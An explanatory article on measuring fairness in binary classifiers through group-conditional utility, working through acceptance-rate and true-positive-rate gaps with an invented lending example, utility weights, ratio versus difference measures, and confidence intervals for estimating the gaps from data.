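# Group-conditional utility as a fairness measure: acceptance-rate gaps and true-positive-rate gaps in binary classifiers

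## Binary classifiers, groups and base rates

Group-conditional utility measures how a yes-or-no decision rule works out for different social groups. An analyst assigns a number to each combination of decision and outcome (such as a loan granted and repaid, or a loan refused to someone who would have repaid it), then compares each group's average. Two of the most common fairness measures are special cases of it. The acceptance-rate gap compares how often each group gets a yes, and the true-positive-rate gap makes the same comparison among qualified people only. Researchers still use both routinely. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on machine-learning models for data in tables, reports them and describes such gaps as standard in fairness evaluations of binary classifiers. The two measures often give conflicting results, and much of the debate about them is over how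 to interpret the conflict.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A binary classifier is a rule that puts each case into one of two classes. Lenders use such rules on loan applications, employers on job candidates, and courts on people awaiting trial. In each setting, the outcome that matters most hasn't happened yet, so the decision-maker has to rely on the information on file.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of fairness definitions, uses the following notation for lending. The outcome Y is 1 for a person who would repay a loan and 0 for a person who would default. The decision D is 1 if the lender grants the loan and 0 if the lender refuses it. G is the person's group. Below, "qualified" means only that Y = 1, regardless of the person's character or need.

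The groups are usually defined by an attribute that discrimination law protects, such as race or sex. Most technical work considers one attribute at a time and only two groups. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but as Mitchell and colleagues point out, it can miss discrimination against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as Black women.

Most classifiers work in two steps. A statistical model first turns a person's file into a score, which here runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the chance that Y = 1. The lender then picks a threshold and accepts everyone whose score reaches it. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive explainer by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, lets the reader move the threshold and see the effect on simulated borrowers. With a low threshold, the lender accepts many people who default, while with a high one it turns away many who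 would have repaid. As long as the scores of good and bad borrowers overlap, every threshold produces some mistakes.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The textbook chapter *Classification* sets out the standard result that, if a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, accepting anyone whose chance of repaying is above one half minimizes expected loss. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, a lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, so it would break even only when the chance of repayment is 0.7.

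Each decision has one of four results:

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Loan granted (D = 1)** | true positive | false positive |
| **Loan refused (D = 0)** | false negative | true negative |

"Positive" here means that the lender approves the application. Credit analysts often predict default instead, in which case "positive" means a predicted default and a false positive is a good borrower whom the lender turned away. A bank's fairness audit may use either convention, and it is worth checking which before reading its numbers.

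Four rates follow from these definitions, each of them worked out separately for each group:

- The **base rate**, π, is the share of the group that is qualified: P(Y=1 | G).
- The **acceptance rate** is the share of the group that the lender accepts: P(D=1 | G). Some authors call it the selection rate.
- The **true-positive rate** (TPR) is the share of the group's qualified members whom the lender accepts: P(D=1 | Y=1, G).
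- The **false-positive rate** (FPR) is the share of the group's unqualified members whom the lender accepts: P(D=1 | Y=0, G).

A group's acceptance rate is the share of all its members who are accepted, so it can be computed from a record of decisions. The true-positive rate is the share of qualified members who are accepted, and computing it requires knowing who was qualified. A lender lacks some of this information because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

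*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) covers more than 30 million US applications for home-purchase loans from 2018 to 2024. Lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White applicants, an acceptance-rate gap of about 15 percentage points. The TPR gap cannot be calculated from the same public files, which do not even contain credit scores. García and Garriga therefore think the unexplained part of the acceptance-rate gap probably reflects a mixture of missing information about creditworthiness and possible differences in treatment.

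### Two groups of 1,000 applicants

An invented example avoids this difficulty because we can specify who would repay. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and the lender's model gives each applicant one of four scores.

| Score | Group 1: applicants | Group 1: qualified | Group 2: applicants | Group 2: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 600 | 480 | 150 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
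| 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 150 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 600 | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **600** | **1,000** | **300** |

The base rates are π₁ = 0.60 and π₂ = 0.30. A base rate describes recorded outcomes, which may result from injustice. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem societal bias, and it persists even when the data are accurate and representative. For example, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, attribute at least half of the differences in delinquency between American hometowns to childhood exposure, which no borrower chose.

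A difference of this size is plausible. Bakker and colleagues linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, and found that by age 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of White Americans had a payment at least 90 days overdue on their credit report. The other 27% and 64%, respectively, had none. The most common cause was an unpaid phone, television or utility bill, so these figures are not loan repayment rates, but lenders use this kind of record to judge applicants.

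The scores in the table are also calibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies. Of the people with a score of 0.8, 80% are qualified in both group 1 (480 of 600) and group 2 (120 of 150), and the other three scores match their frequencies in the same way. Calibration describes the people who share a score collectively, so it does not imply that each applicant with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of repaying. A model with more information might split the same 600 people into very safe and rather risky borrowers.

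Real scores are not always calibrated for every group. In a test in *Classification*, an ordinary machine-learning model trained on census data to predict income was close to calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups, with no special effort to make it so. Credit scores are less well calibrated. Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with the same score, 650 on the common VantageScore scale, 61% of Black borrowers fell seriously behind on a payment within four years, against 47% of White and 39% of Asian borrowers.

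One reason may be that a model is generally calibrated within groups only if it can detect group membership from its data, and American credit scores may not use race, income, location or age. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), an account of the study for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that the researchers blame the information in credit files and not any particular scoring formula.

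The example therefore assumes easier conditions than a real lender faces. This is useful because any gap in the example cannot result from the score meaning different things for group 1 and group 2.

### One threshold for everyone

Now suppose the lender uses a single-threshold rule, accepting everyone with a score of at least 0.5, whatever their group. In both groups, the applicants at 0.8 and 0.6 get loans, and the applicants at 0.4 and 0.1 do not.

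| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap (group 1 minus group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 700 | 250 | |
| True positives | 540 | 180 | |
| False positives | 160 | 70 | |
| False negatives | 60 | 120 | |
| True negatives | 240 | 630 | |
| **Acceptance rate** | 0.70 | 0.25 | **0.45** |
| **TPR** | 0.90 | 0.60 | **0.30** |
| **FPR** | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The acceptance-rate gap is 0.45 and the TPR gap is 0.30. Neither is small, and the lender never looked at anyone's group.

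The acceptance-rate gap arises because group 1 has more people with high scores. The TPR gap is less obvious, since it compares only people who would repay. It arises even with a calibrated score and a common threshold, because qualified people in the two groups have different scores. In group 1, 480 of the 600 qualified applicants have a score of 0.8. In group 2, only 120 of the 300 do, and another 120 have a score of 0.4 or 0.1, which is below the threshold. Those 120 would repay, but the lender cannot distinguish them from a larger number of applicants with the same scores who would not.

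Moving the threshold changes the gap in true-positive rates but does not remove it. The rates are 0.80 and 0.40 at a threshold of 0.7, and 0.97 and 0.80 at 0.3. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. At any shared threshold, the 50% group has more of its unqualified members accepted and fewer of its qualified members refused, as group 1 does here.

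Such gaps can also arise when base rates are equal. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, the "blue" and "orange" borrowers are equally likely to repay and differ only in how their scores are spread out. The most profitable common threshold still gives the orange group fewer loans, and orange borrowers who would repay are less likely to get one than blue borrowers who would. Someone who sees a gap in real data therefore cannot attribute it to unequal base rates without checking.

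The lender decides correctly for 780 people in group 1 and 810 in group 2, so accuracy is higher for group 2. Among people who get loans, 77% repay in group 1 and 72% in group 2. Each score means the same thing in both groups, but the repayment rates differ because more of group 1's borrowers come from the 0.8 row of the table. Someone who looked only at these rates might conclude that the lender was being slightly too generous to group 2.

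### Which gap, if either, shows unfairness

The single-threshold rule can reasonably be defended as fair. It gives people with the same score the same decision, and Mitchell and colleagues list it as a definition of fairness in its own right. If the score is a good estimate of the chance of repayment, and the lender's gains and losses add up person by person, the rule also yields the best total within each group, so the lender is not sacrificing one group's results to improve the other's.

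A qualified applicant in group 2 could object that the lender refuses 40% of qualified people in her group but only 10% in group 1. Google Research's *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (2016) addresses this objection with the principle that, among people who actually pay back their loans, the rate of favourable predictions should not depend on race or gender. This condition, usually called equal opportunity, is met when the TPR gap is zero.

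Other critics would start with the 0.45. An acceptance-rate gap of zero, called demographic parity or statistical parity, appeals to people who think each group has an equal claim to the loans, or who distrust the records that label one group less qualified. For them too, the number alone does not settle whether the classifier is fair. In *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial built on synthetic hiring data, a model selects 23% of the men, 15% of the women and 11% of the non-binary applicants. The tutorial treats these differences as grounds for further investigation, but does not call them a problem without more context.

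Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. Google's *Fairness*, part of a course for developers, gives the example of a university with 80 applicants from a majority group, 35 of them qualified, and 20 from a minority group, 15 of them qualified. If the university admits 16 majority students and 4 minority students, all qualified, both groups have an acceptance rate of 20%, but it has admitted 46% of the qualified majority students and only 27% of the qualified minority students. If it instead admits 14 and 6, as in a companion lesson from Google, it admits 40% of the qualified students in each group, but the acceptance rates become 17.5% and 30%. Both outcomes fill 20 places, and which one looks fair depends on which rate is used to compare the groups.

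Real credit scores raise the same difficulty. By the calibration test, they are too generous to Black borrowers, who fall behind more often than White borrowers with the same score. But Horwich also reports a comparison restricted to people with spotless payment records both before and after the scoring date, which is similar to comparing true-positive rates. Among these people, Black 25-year-olds had scores more than 30 points lower on average than White 25-year-olds, so by this test the scores are too harsh on Black borrowers.

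For the lender with 2,000 applicants, it is still unclear whether the 0.45, the 0.30 or neither is evidence that group 2 is treated unfairly. It is also unclear who would gain and who would lose if the lender changed its rule to bring one of those numbers to zero.

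## Defining a fairness measure as a gap in group utility

The acceptance-rate gap of 0.45 and the TPR gap of 0.30 come from the same 2,000 decisions. In both, an applicant counts as 1 if the lender accepts her and 0 if it refuses her, and the gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. They differ only in that the acceptance-rate gap averages over all applicants in each group, while the TPR gap averages over just those who would repay.

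Several teams of researchers have put measures like these into a common form. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, build a measure from four choices:

1. Whose utility counts. Here it is the applicants' utility, with the applicants sorted into group 1 and group 2. The lender's profit is a separate matter.
2. How good or bad each combination of decision and outcome is for the applicant. The analyst gives each of the four combinations a number, or weight.
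3. Which part of each group to compare. This can be everyone, or only people who have something in common, such as being qualified.
4. How to compare the groups' values. The standard measures all look for equality, although there are other options, such as doing the best one can for the worst-off group.

"Utility" means whatever number the analyst assigns. It could represent money, years of healthy life, or a positive decision.

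### The formula

Write the weights as w with two subscripts, the decision first and the outcome second. Then w₁₁ is the value of getting a loan and repaying it, and w₁₀ is the value of getting a loan and defaulting. For refused applicants, w₀₁ applies to someone who would have repaid and w₀₀ to someone who would have defaulted. One applicant's utility is

u(D, Y) = w₁₁·D·Y + w₁₀·D·(1 − Y) + w₀₁·(1 − D)·Y + w₀₀·(1 − D)·(1 − Y)

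Three of the four terms are zero for any given person, so the expression just picks out the weight that applies to her. The group utility is the average of these numbers:

U(f, g) = E[u(D, Y) | C, G = g]

Here f is the classifier, which determines D for every applicant, g is the group, and C is the condition that selects the people to compare. E means the average. U is called a utility functional because it takes a whole function, f, and returns a number. The fairness measure is the gap U(f, 1) − U(f, 2).

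For the single-threshold rule with no condition, the counts from the loan example give

U(f, 1) = 0.54·w₁₁ + 0.16·w₁₀ + 0.06·w₀₁ + 0.24·w₀₀

U(f, 2) = 0.18·w₁₁ + 0.07·w₁₀ + 0.12·w₀₁ + 0.63·w₀₀

gap = 0.36·w₁₁ + 0.09·w₁₀ − 0.06·w₀₁ − 0.39·w₀₀

The acceptance-rate gap comes from giving every acceptance a weight of 1 and every refusal a weight of 0, so w₁₁ = w₁₀ = 1 and w₀₁ = w₀₀ = 0. Then u(D, Y) = D. Because D is always 0 or 1, its average is the share of ones, so U(f, g) = P(D=1 | G=g), the acceptance rate. The gap is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45.

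For the TPR gap, the condition C is Y = 1. This includes only qualified people, so w₁₀ and w₀₀ don't apply. With w₁₁ = 1 and w₀₁ = 0, the group utility is the true-positive rate, P(D=1 | Y=1, G=g), and the gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

Baumann and colleagues give the TPR weights as w₁₁ = w₀₁ = 1 in one sentence of their paper. This must be a slip, because every qualified applicant would then count as 1 with or without a loan, and the gap would be zero for any classifier. Their Proposition 4.3 correctly requires w₁₁ and w₀₁ to differ.

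### Changing the weights

The choice of 1 and 0 is partly a convenience. Suppose an acceptance is worth a and a refusal is worth b, whatever the outcome. The group utility is then

U(f, g) = b + (a − b) × (acceptance rate of group g)

Subtracting one group's utility from the other's gives a gap of (a − b) × 0.45. For instance, if a loan is worth $2,000 to an applicant and a refusal costs her $50 in wasted time, the groups' utilities are $1,385 and $462.50, and the gap is $922.50, or 0.45 × $2,050.

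The gap is zero exactly when the acceptance rates are equal, so Baumann and colleagues conclude that adding a constant to all the weights, or multiplying them all by the same nonzero factor, doesn't change the criterion. If a is less than b because a "yes" is unwelcome, as in selection for a tax audit, the gap changes sign, but a gap of zero still means that the acceptance rates are equal.

The same algebra works for the TPR gap, which becomes (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × 0.30. The other two weights can take any value, since nobody in the comparison has Y = 0.

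The acceptance-rate gap may not equal the gap in unconditional utility when a loan's value depends on whether the borrower repays. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to a borrower who repays and 0.5 to one who defaults. The unconditional utilities are now 0.62 and 0.215, so their gap is 0.405, while the TPR gap is still 0.30. Equal acceptance rates would no longer guarantee a utility gap of zero, because the group with more defaulters among its borrowers would get less utility from the same number of loans.

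When the value of acceptance differs by group, equal utility no longer means equal acceptance rates or equal true-positive rates. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to people in group 1 and 1.5 to people in group 2, who have fewer other places to borrow. Acceptance rates of 0.70 and 0.25 then give utilities of 0.70 and 0.375. Equal acceptance rates would give group 2 higher utility, so equal utility would require accepting group 2 at two-thirds of group 1's rate. If utility were measured only among qualified people, the same values would require group 2's true-positive rate to be two-thirds of group 1's.

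The acceptance-rate gap and the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap can serve as measures of benefit only if a positive decision is worth the same in both groups. For the TPR gap, this has to hold only among qualified people. A positive decision could realistically be worth more in one group than in the other. Baumann and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people with the same resources do not always have the same real options.

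### The same decisions under other weights and conditions

Other weights and conditions produce other familiar measures. A dash marks a weight that the condition makes irrelevant.

| Measure | w₁₁, w₁₀, w₀₁, w₀₀ | People compared | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 1, 1, 0, 0 | everyone | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| TPR | 1, –, 0, – | qualified | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
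| FPR | –, 1, –, 0 | unqualified | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average of D·Y | 1, 0, 0, 0 | everyone | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy | 1, 0, 0, 1 | everyone | 0.78 | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| Precision | 1, 0, –, – | accepted | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

The average of D·Y is easy to confuse with the TPR. Both count a qualified person who gets a loan as 1 and a qualified person who doesn't as 0. But the average of D·Y is taken over the whole group, so unqualified people are in it too, as zeros, and a group with many of them has a low average however well the lender treats its qualified members. In symbols,

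E[D·Y | G=g] = P(Y=1 | G=g) × P(D=1 | Y=1, G=g)

which is the base rate times the TPR. In group 1 this is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, and in group 2 it is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18.

Equalizing this average is therefore a third criterion, separate from demographic parity and equal opportunity. If the lender accepted 90% of the qualified people in each group, the TPR gap would be zero, but the averages would be 0.54 for group 1 and 0.27 for group 2. Group 2's average can't exceed 0.30, even if all its qualified members get loans. To equalize the averages, the lender would have to keep group 1's average at or below 0.30, which means refusing at least half of the people in group 1 who would repay.

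Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study scarce goods such as specialist medical appointments and places in programmes for gifted children. They define a group's utility as the average of D·Y because they care about how many patients a clinic successfully diagnoses, or how many talented children a programme admits. They call this definition a design choice and show that the resulting criterion agrees with equal opportunity when base rates are equal. When base rates differ, equal opportunity directs more of the resource to the group with the higher base rate than their criterion does. They also point out that conditioning on Y = 1 would remove this difference.

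When the measure includes everyone in each group, a shortage of qualified people in group 2 lowers that group's measured utility. Counting only qualified people removes this effect, so the measure covers only how the lender treats them.

### Precision

Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of accepted people who are qualified. It fits the formula with D = 1 as the condition, and Baumann and colleagues prove that equalizing it is a criterion of the same general kind, provided that w₁₁ and w₁₀ differ from each other and each is the same for both groups. But precision behaves differently from the other measures in the table because the lender's decisions determine who is compared.

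Suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 0.5 for group 1 and raises the threshold for group 2 to 0.7. A hundred people in group 2 with a score of 0.6 lose their loans, and 60 of them would have repaid. Group 2's acceptance rate falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and its TPR from 0.60 to 0.40. However, its precision rises from 0.72 to 0.80, overtaking group 1's 0.77, even though the only change for group 2's members is that some of them lost loans.

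This cannot happen with the acceptance rate or the TPR. The TPR's denominators are fixed at 600 and 300 people, so accepting one more qualified member of group 2 always adds 1/300 to that group's TPR, whereas the effect on precision depends on who else the lender accepts.

If a lender tossed a coin to choose between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 for group 2, the group's expected TPR would be 0.50, halfway between the two thresholds' TPRs of 0.60 and 0.40. On average, the lender would accept 200 people from the group, 150 of them qualified. These averages give a precision of 0.75, slightly below 0.76, the midpoint of the two thresholds' precisions of 0.72 and 0.80.

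Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, turn this into a general distinction. They describe a group's treatment by the probability of one event given another, such as the probability of acceptance given that a person is qualified. Such a probability is a group utility with weights of 0 and 1. Of the eleven measures they list, seven are linear, meaning they are sums of acceptance probabilities with fixed coefficients. The other four, including precision, condition on the decision and are ratios of two such sums. Some methods for training fair classifiers handle only linear measures, but Celis and colleagues designed theirs to handle both kinds.

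### Difference or ratio

This formula defines the gap as a difference, but many authors use a ratio instead. Celis and colleagues divide the smallest group value by the largest, so that 1 means perfect equality, and require the result to reach some minimum. In the loan example, the ratio is 0.25/0.70 = 0.36 for acceptance rates and 0.60/0.90 = 0.67 for true-positive rates. Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Fairness Field Guide* that analysts often set the minimum for acceptance rates at 0.8, to match the four-fifths rule in American discrimination law.

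Celis and colleagues use "statistical rate" for the acceptance rate of a single group, but the fairness measure they compute from it is a ratio. A reader who sees a statistical rate of 0.36 should check which of the two it is. The sign convention for differences also varies. Baumann and colleagues use the absolute value, 0.45, which doesn't show which group has the higher value. Celis and colleagues also define a version that subtracts the largest value from the smallest, giving −0.45.

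Two positive values have a difference of zero exactly when their ratio is 1. When the values are unequal, the difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions. Acceptance rates of 3% and 1% differ by only two percentage points, but the first is three times the second.

A ratio also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every weight in the loan example changes the utilities from 0.70 and 0.25 to 1.70 and 1.25. The difference is still 0.45, but the ratio rises from 0.36 to 0.74. If some utilities are negative, which can easily happen when the weights include the harm of a default, the ratio may be meaningless. Ratios are therefore safest for plain rates, where zero means that nobody got a loan.

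Even with plain rates, it matters whether the analyst counts acceptances or refusals. García and Garriga found denial rates of 27.2% for Black mortgage applicants and 12.1% for White applicants, so 72.8% and 87.9% were not denied. The difference between the groups is the same size either way, but the ratio of the non-denial rates is 0.83, which looks fairly close to equal, while the ratio of the denial rates is 0.44. An analyst could therefore make the disparity look small or large by choosing which outcome to count.

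### Benefit above a threshold, and who could have qualified

Blandin and Kash (2023) argue in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* that a favourable prediction is not always a good outcome for the person. A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal. They therefore replace the decision with a number for the person's benefit and compare the share of each group whose benefit reaches some threshold. They also allow comparing average benefit, but prefer the threshold version, partly because a few extreme cases can dominate an average. Both versions fit the formula above. For the threshold version, u is 1 when the benefit reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

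They tested the measure on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applications, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad risk, 1 to refusing a good risk and 0 to a correct decision. They assumed that the applicant's interests match the lender's, so her benefit is the negative of the lender's cost. They set the threshold for a good outcome at a benefit of −1, which means an applicant does well unless she defaults. They then ran six classification algorithms and compared men with women. There seemed to be a trade-off between fairness and low cost when fairness was measured by the ratio of acceptance rates or the ratio of true-positive rates, but there was none when it was measured by the ratio of benefits.

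This result is not very surprising, because the benefit is the lender's cost with the sign changed, so algorithms that keep this cost low do well on it. With the same weights and threshold in the loan example, 84% of applicants in group 1 and 93% in group 2 avoid a default, so the gap is −0.09 and group 2 appears to be favoured. But a lender could raise group 2 to 100% by refusing everyone in it, because the measure counts a wrongful refusal as a good outcome. With a threshold of 0 instead of −1, it no longer does, and the measure becomes accuracy, with a gap of −0.03. Blandin and Kash see disagreement about benefits and thresholds as a useful feature of their framework, because it separates how a decision affects people from what is fair. That seems right, but it also means that the quality of their results depends on how well the threshold is chosen.

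Their second change redefines "qualified". Equal opportunity usually relies on the recorded outcome, which the decision itself sometimes affects. Blandin and Kash count a person as qualified if some available decision rule would have produced a good result for both her and the decision-maker. In their example, adapted from Imai and Jiang, a judge detains or releases each of 1,000 invented prisoners, and some prisoners reoffend only because of the judge's decision.

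| Type of prisoner | Minority: detained, released | Majority: detained, released |
|---|---|---|
| Never reoffends | 40, 160 | 40, 160 |
| Reoffends only if detained | 40, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Reoffends only if released | 80, 10 | 80, 80 |
| Always reoffends | 120, 30 | 80, 20 |

Going by recorded outcomes, 300 people in each group did not reoffend, and the judge released 180 of them in each group, so both true-positive rates are 60% and the gap is zero. But the judge detained 40 of the 60 minority prisoners who reoffend only if detained, compared with 20 of the 40 in the majority. Detention made these people reoffend, so they were not counted as qualified. Blandin and Kash instead count everyone who would not have reoffended if released. The judge released 69% of the 260 such people in the minority and 75% of the 240 in the majority.

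This changes nothing in the loan example, because Y = 1 already means that a person *would* repay, whether or not she got the loan. The two definitions differ when the lender has more options than a single yes or no. In another of the paper's examples, people apply twice. "Prime" applicants have a 70% chance of repaying the first time and 80% the second, while "subprime" applicants have a 60% chance and then 70%. The lender does best by granting a loan when the chance of repayment is at least two-thirds. If qualification depends only on the first application, subprime applicants never qualify, even though they are as likely to repay on their second application as prime applicants are on their first.

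This definition requires knowing what would have happened under decisions that nobody made. Blandin and Kash suggest estimating those outcomes with methods from causal inference. The result also depends on which decision rules count as available, and a lender and an applicant may well disagree about that.

### The moral assumptions behind each choice

An analyst who uses the acceptance rate to measure group utility assumes that a loan has the same value whether the borrower repays or defaults, and that a refusal has the same value for everyone. Because she calculates the rate over the whole group, she also treats every member as having the same claim to a loan. The assumption of equal value is hard to accept in lending, where a default can do lasting damage to someone's finances. It is more plausible for a place on a training course, which may do some good even to people who don't finish.

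The TPR gap leaves out defaulters, so measuring it doesn't require deciding what a loan is worth to them. According to Baumann and colleagues, a bank that applies equal opportunity to men and women assumes that a loan benefits everyone equally, that only people who would repay have a claim to one, and that the consequences for everybody else don't matter. They think all three assumptions are open to dispute. For example, a loan might help or ruin someone who cannot repay it, and the TPR gap would be the same in either case.

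If utility is defined as D·Y, a loan that ends in default has zero utility, and equal average utility requires the two groups to have the same number of successful loans per head, however many of their members are qualified. Accuracy is the strangest choice of utility from an applicant's point of view, because a refused applicant gets the maximum utility if the lender was right that she would default.

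Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, reach similar conclusions from the economics of equal opportunity. Economists in that tradition divide the causes of a person's success into circumstances, such as family background, and "effort", meaning everything she can fairly be held responsible for. In the version that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, people who make the same effort should have the same prospects whatever their circumstances. To apply this to classifiers, Heidari and colleagues subtract what a person deserves from what she gets. They then require that, among people who deserve the same, this difference has the same distribution in every group.

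If people deserve a loan exactly when they would repay it, qualified applicants score 0 when accepted and −1 when refused, while unqualified applicants score 1 when accepted and 0 when refused. The average for qualified applicants is −0.10 in group 1 and −0.40 in group 2, and the average for unqualified applicants is 0.40 in group 1 and 0.10 in group 2. Both gaps are 0.30, the same as the TPR and FPR gaps, because subtracting what people deserve shifts every score in each comparison by the same constant. Equality of opportunity in this sense therefore requires closing both gaps, which is equalized odds. The machine-learning criterion called "equal opportunity" is weaker because it covers only qualified applicants. If everyone deserves a loan equally, the same procedure yields demographic parity.

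Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point is using Y to measure what people deserve, since past injustice may have shaped Y. Under this scheme, a person who would default because she grew up poor is as undeserving as someone who would default out of carelessness.

Precision does not fit the Rawlsian version, which requires that what a person deserves not depend on the classifier. Heidari and colleagues fit it into another version, luck egalitarianism, by treating the prediction as what a person deserves and the outcome as what she gets. In their example, online students receive a forecast of whether they will pass a difficult oral exam, and those who fail must wait a year to try again. Passing has value to the students but the forecast in itself does not, and the forecast depends on how they have studied. Equal precision then means that students who are told they will pass are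 equally likely to pass, whatever their race. Lending fits this account poorly because the decision itself gives the applicant something she wants.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who helped develop the four-part framework, have since become more cautious about what such criteria measure. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), they point out that theories of justice mostly concern what individuals should get, while fairness criteria compare groups. In their view, a group criterion can show only whether departures from a just distribution fall more heavily on some groups than on others, not whether the distribution is just. If a just distribution gives a loan to everyone who would repay, the lender in the example departs from it by refusing 60 such people in group 1 and 120 in group 2. The TPR gap of 0.30 compares those refusals as shares of the qualified applicants in each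 group. A lender that refused half of the qualified applicants in each group would have a TPR gap of zero, but it would refuse 450 qualified people instead of 180.

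## Measuring the two gaps from data

The counts in the loan example come from an invented table, so the gaps of 0.45 and 0.30 are exact. An auditor with real records has to estimate them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the decision and the groups, including the period covered and the way the lender recorded each person's group.
2. Count the people accepted and refused in each group. Where the outcome is known, split both counts into qualified and unqualified.
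3. Compute both gaps from the counts.
4. Attach a measure of uncertainty to each gap.
5. Report the counts along with the gaps.

The first step is to decide which decisions to measure together, and that choice can change the result. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source Python library Fairlearn, describes graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, yet only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed one against men. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. The university-wide gap pooled the separate decisions of all 85 departments, and a lender that pools mortgages with credit cards could make the same mistake.

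An example in the same documentation also shows why the report should include the counts. For 18 invented people in three groups, the equalized-odds difference, which is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, is 1.0, the worst possible value. The largest TPR gap is only 0.2. The 1.0 is the FPR gap, and it comes entirely from three people: the two unqualified members of one group, who are both accepted, and the only unqualified member of another, who is refused. Without the counts, a reader would think the classifier was very unfair.

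### Standard errors for the two gaps

If the 2,000 applicants are a sample from a larger population of similar people, another sample of 2,000 would give slightly different gaps. The standard error measures how much the gaps would typically vary between samples. For a rate p computed from n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a gap between two separate groups, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

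Under the single-threshold rule, this gives

acceptance-rate gap: √(0.70 × 0.30/1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75/1,000) ≈ 0.020

TPR gap: √(0.90 × 0.10/600 + 0.60 × 0.40/300) ≈ 0.031

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. The intervals are 0.41 to 0.49 for the acceptance-rate gap and 0.24 to 0.36 for the TPR gap, both well above zero.

The TPR gap is less certain because only qualified people count towards it. Group 2 has 1,000 applicants but only 300 qualified ones, and those 300 account for 84% of the variance of the TPR gap. If each true-positive rate were estimated from 1,000 qualified people, the standard error would be 0.018, slightly less than that of the acceptance-rate gap. An auditor planning a study should therefore estimate how many qualified people the smaller group is likely to have. Halving the standard error requires four times as many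 qualified people.

When a measure has no convenient formula for its confidence interval, auditors often use the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, recompute the measure, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness adjustments to early-warning systems, resampled within each group 5,000 times to get intervals for that group's rates. It held each method's learned parameters fixed, so the intervals include uncertainty about the test data but not variation from retraining the model.

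These intervals also assume that the question is about future applicants. If a regulator asks only how the lender treated these 2,000 people, the acceptance-rate gap is 0.45, with no sampling error.

### Small groups

If group 2 had only 100 applicants with the same rates, 25 would be accepted, 30 would be qualified, and 18 of the qualified would be accepted. The gaps would still be 0.45 and 0.30, but the interval for the TPR gap would run from 0.12 to 0.48, so the true gap could be modest or very large.

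The formula fails in very small groups. If a lender refuses all ten members of a group, the estimated acceptance rate and its standard error are both 0, which wrongly implies that the estimate has no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula only when the group and the rest of the population each have at least 30 acceptances and 30 refusals. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian estimate, which by default adds one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal to each side of the comparison. For the group of ten, the resulting interval for the acceptance rate extends up to about 0.28. For the group of 100, the Bayesian estimate differs little from the formula. Its interval for the acceptance-rate gap is about 0.35 to 0.53, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 from the formula.

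Ferrara and colleagues also work out how large a group must be for an audit to be useful. If a classifier refuses half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals for the disparity to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If it refuses 90%, even a group in which everyone is refused needs at least 35 members. In a smaller group, it is too likely that everyone would be refused by chance (for 35 people, the probability is 0.9^35, or about 0.025).

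One proposal is to replace fixed cut-offs, such as "any gap above 0.1 is unfair", with a test of whether the gap differs from zero. It was tested on models trained and audited on 20 random splits of COMPAS data, which record the risk scores of criminal defendants in Florida. For one small group, the fixed cut-off reported a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the significance test gave the same answer every time. The test is more stable, but its result also depends on sample size. In a large enough sample, a gap of 0.005 is significant, and in a small one a gap of 0.3 may not be. A non-significant gap in a group of 15 people is therefore no evidence of equal treatment. A confidence interval for the gap is more useful than the test result because it shows which gaps the data can rule out.

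### Many groups and the largest gap

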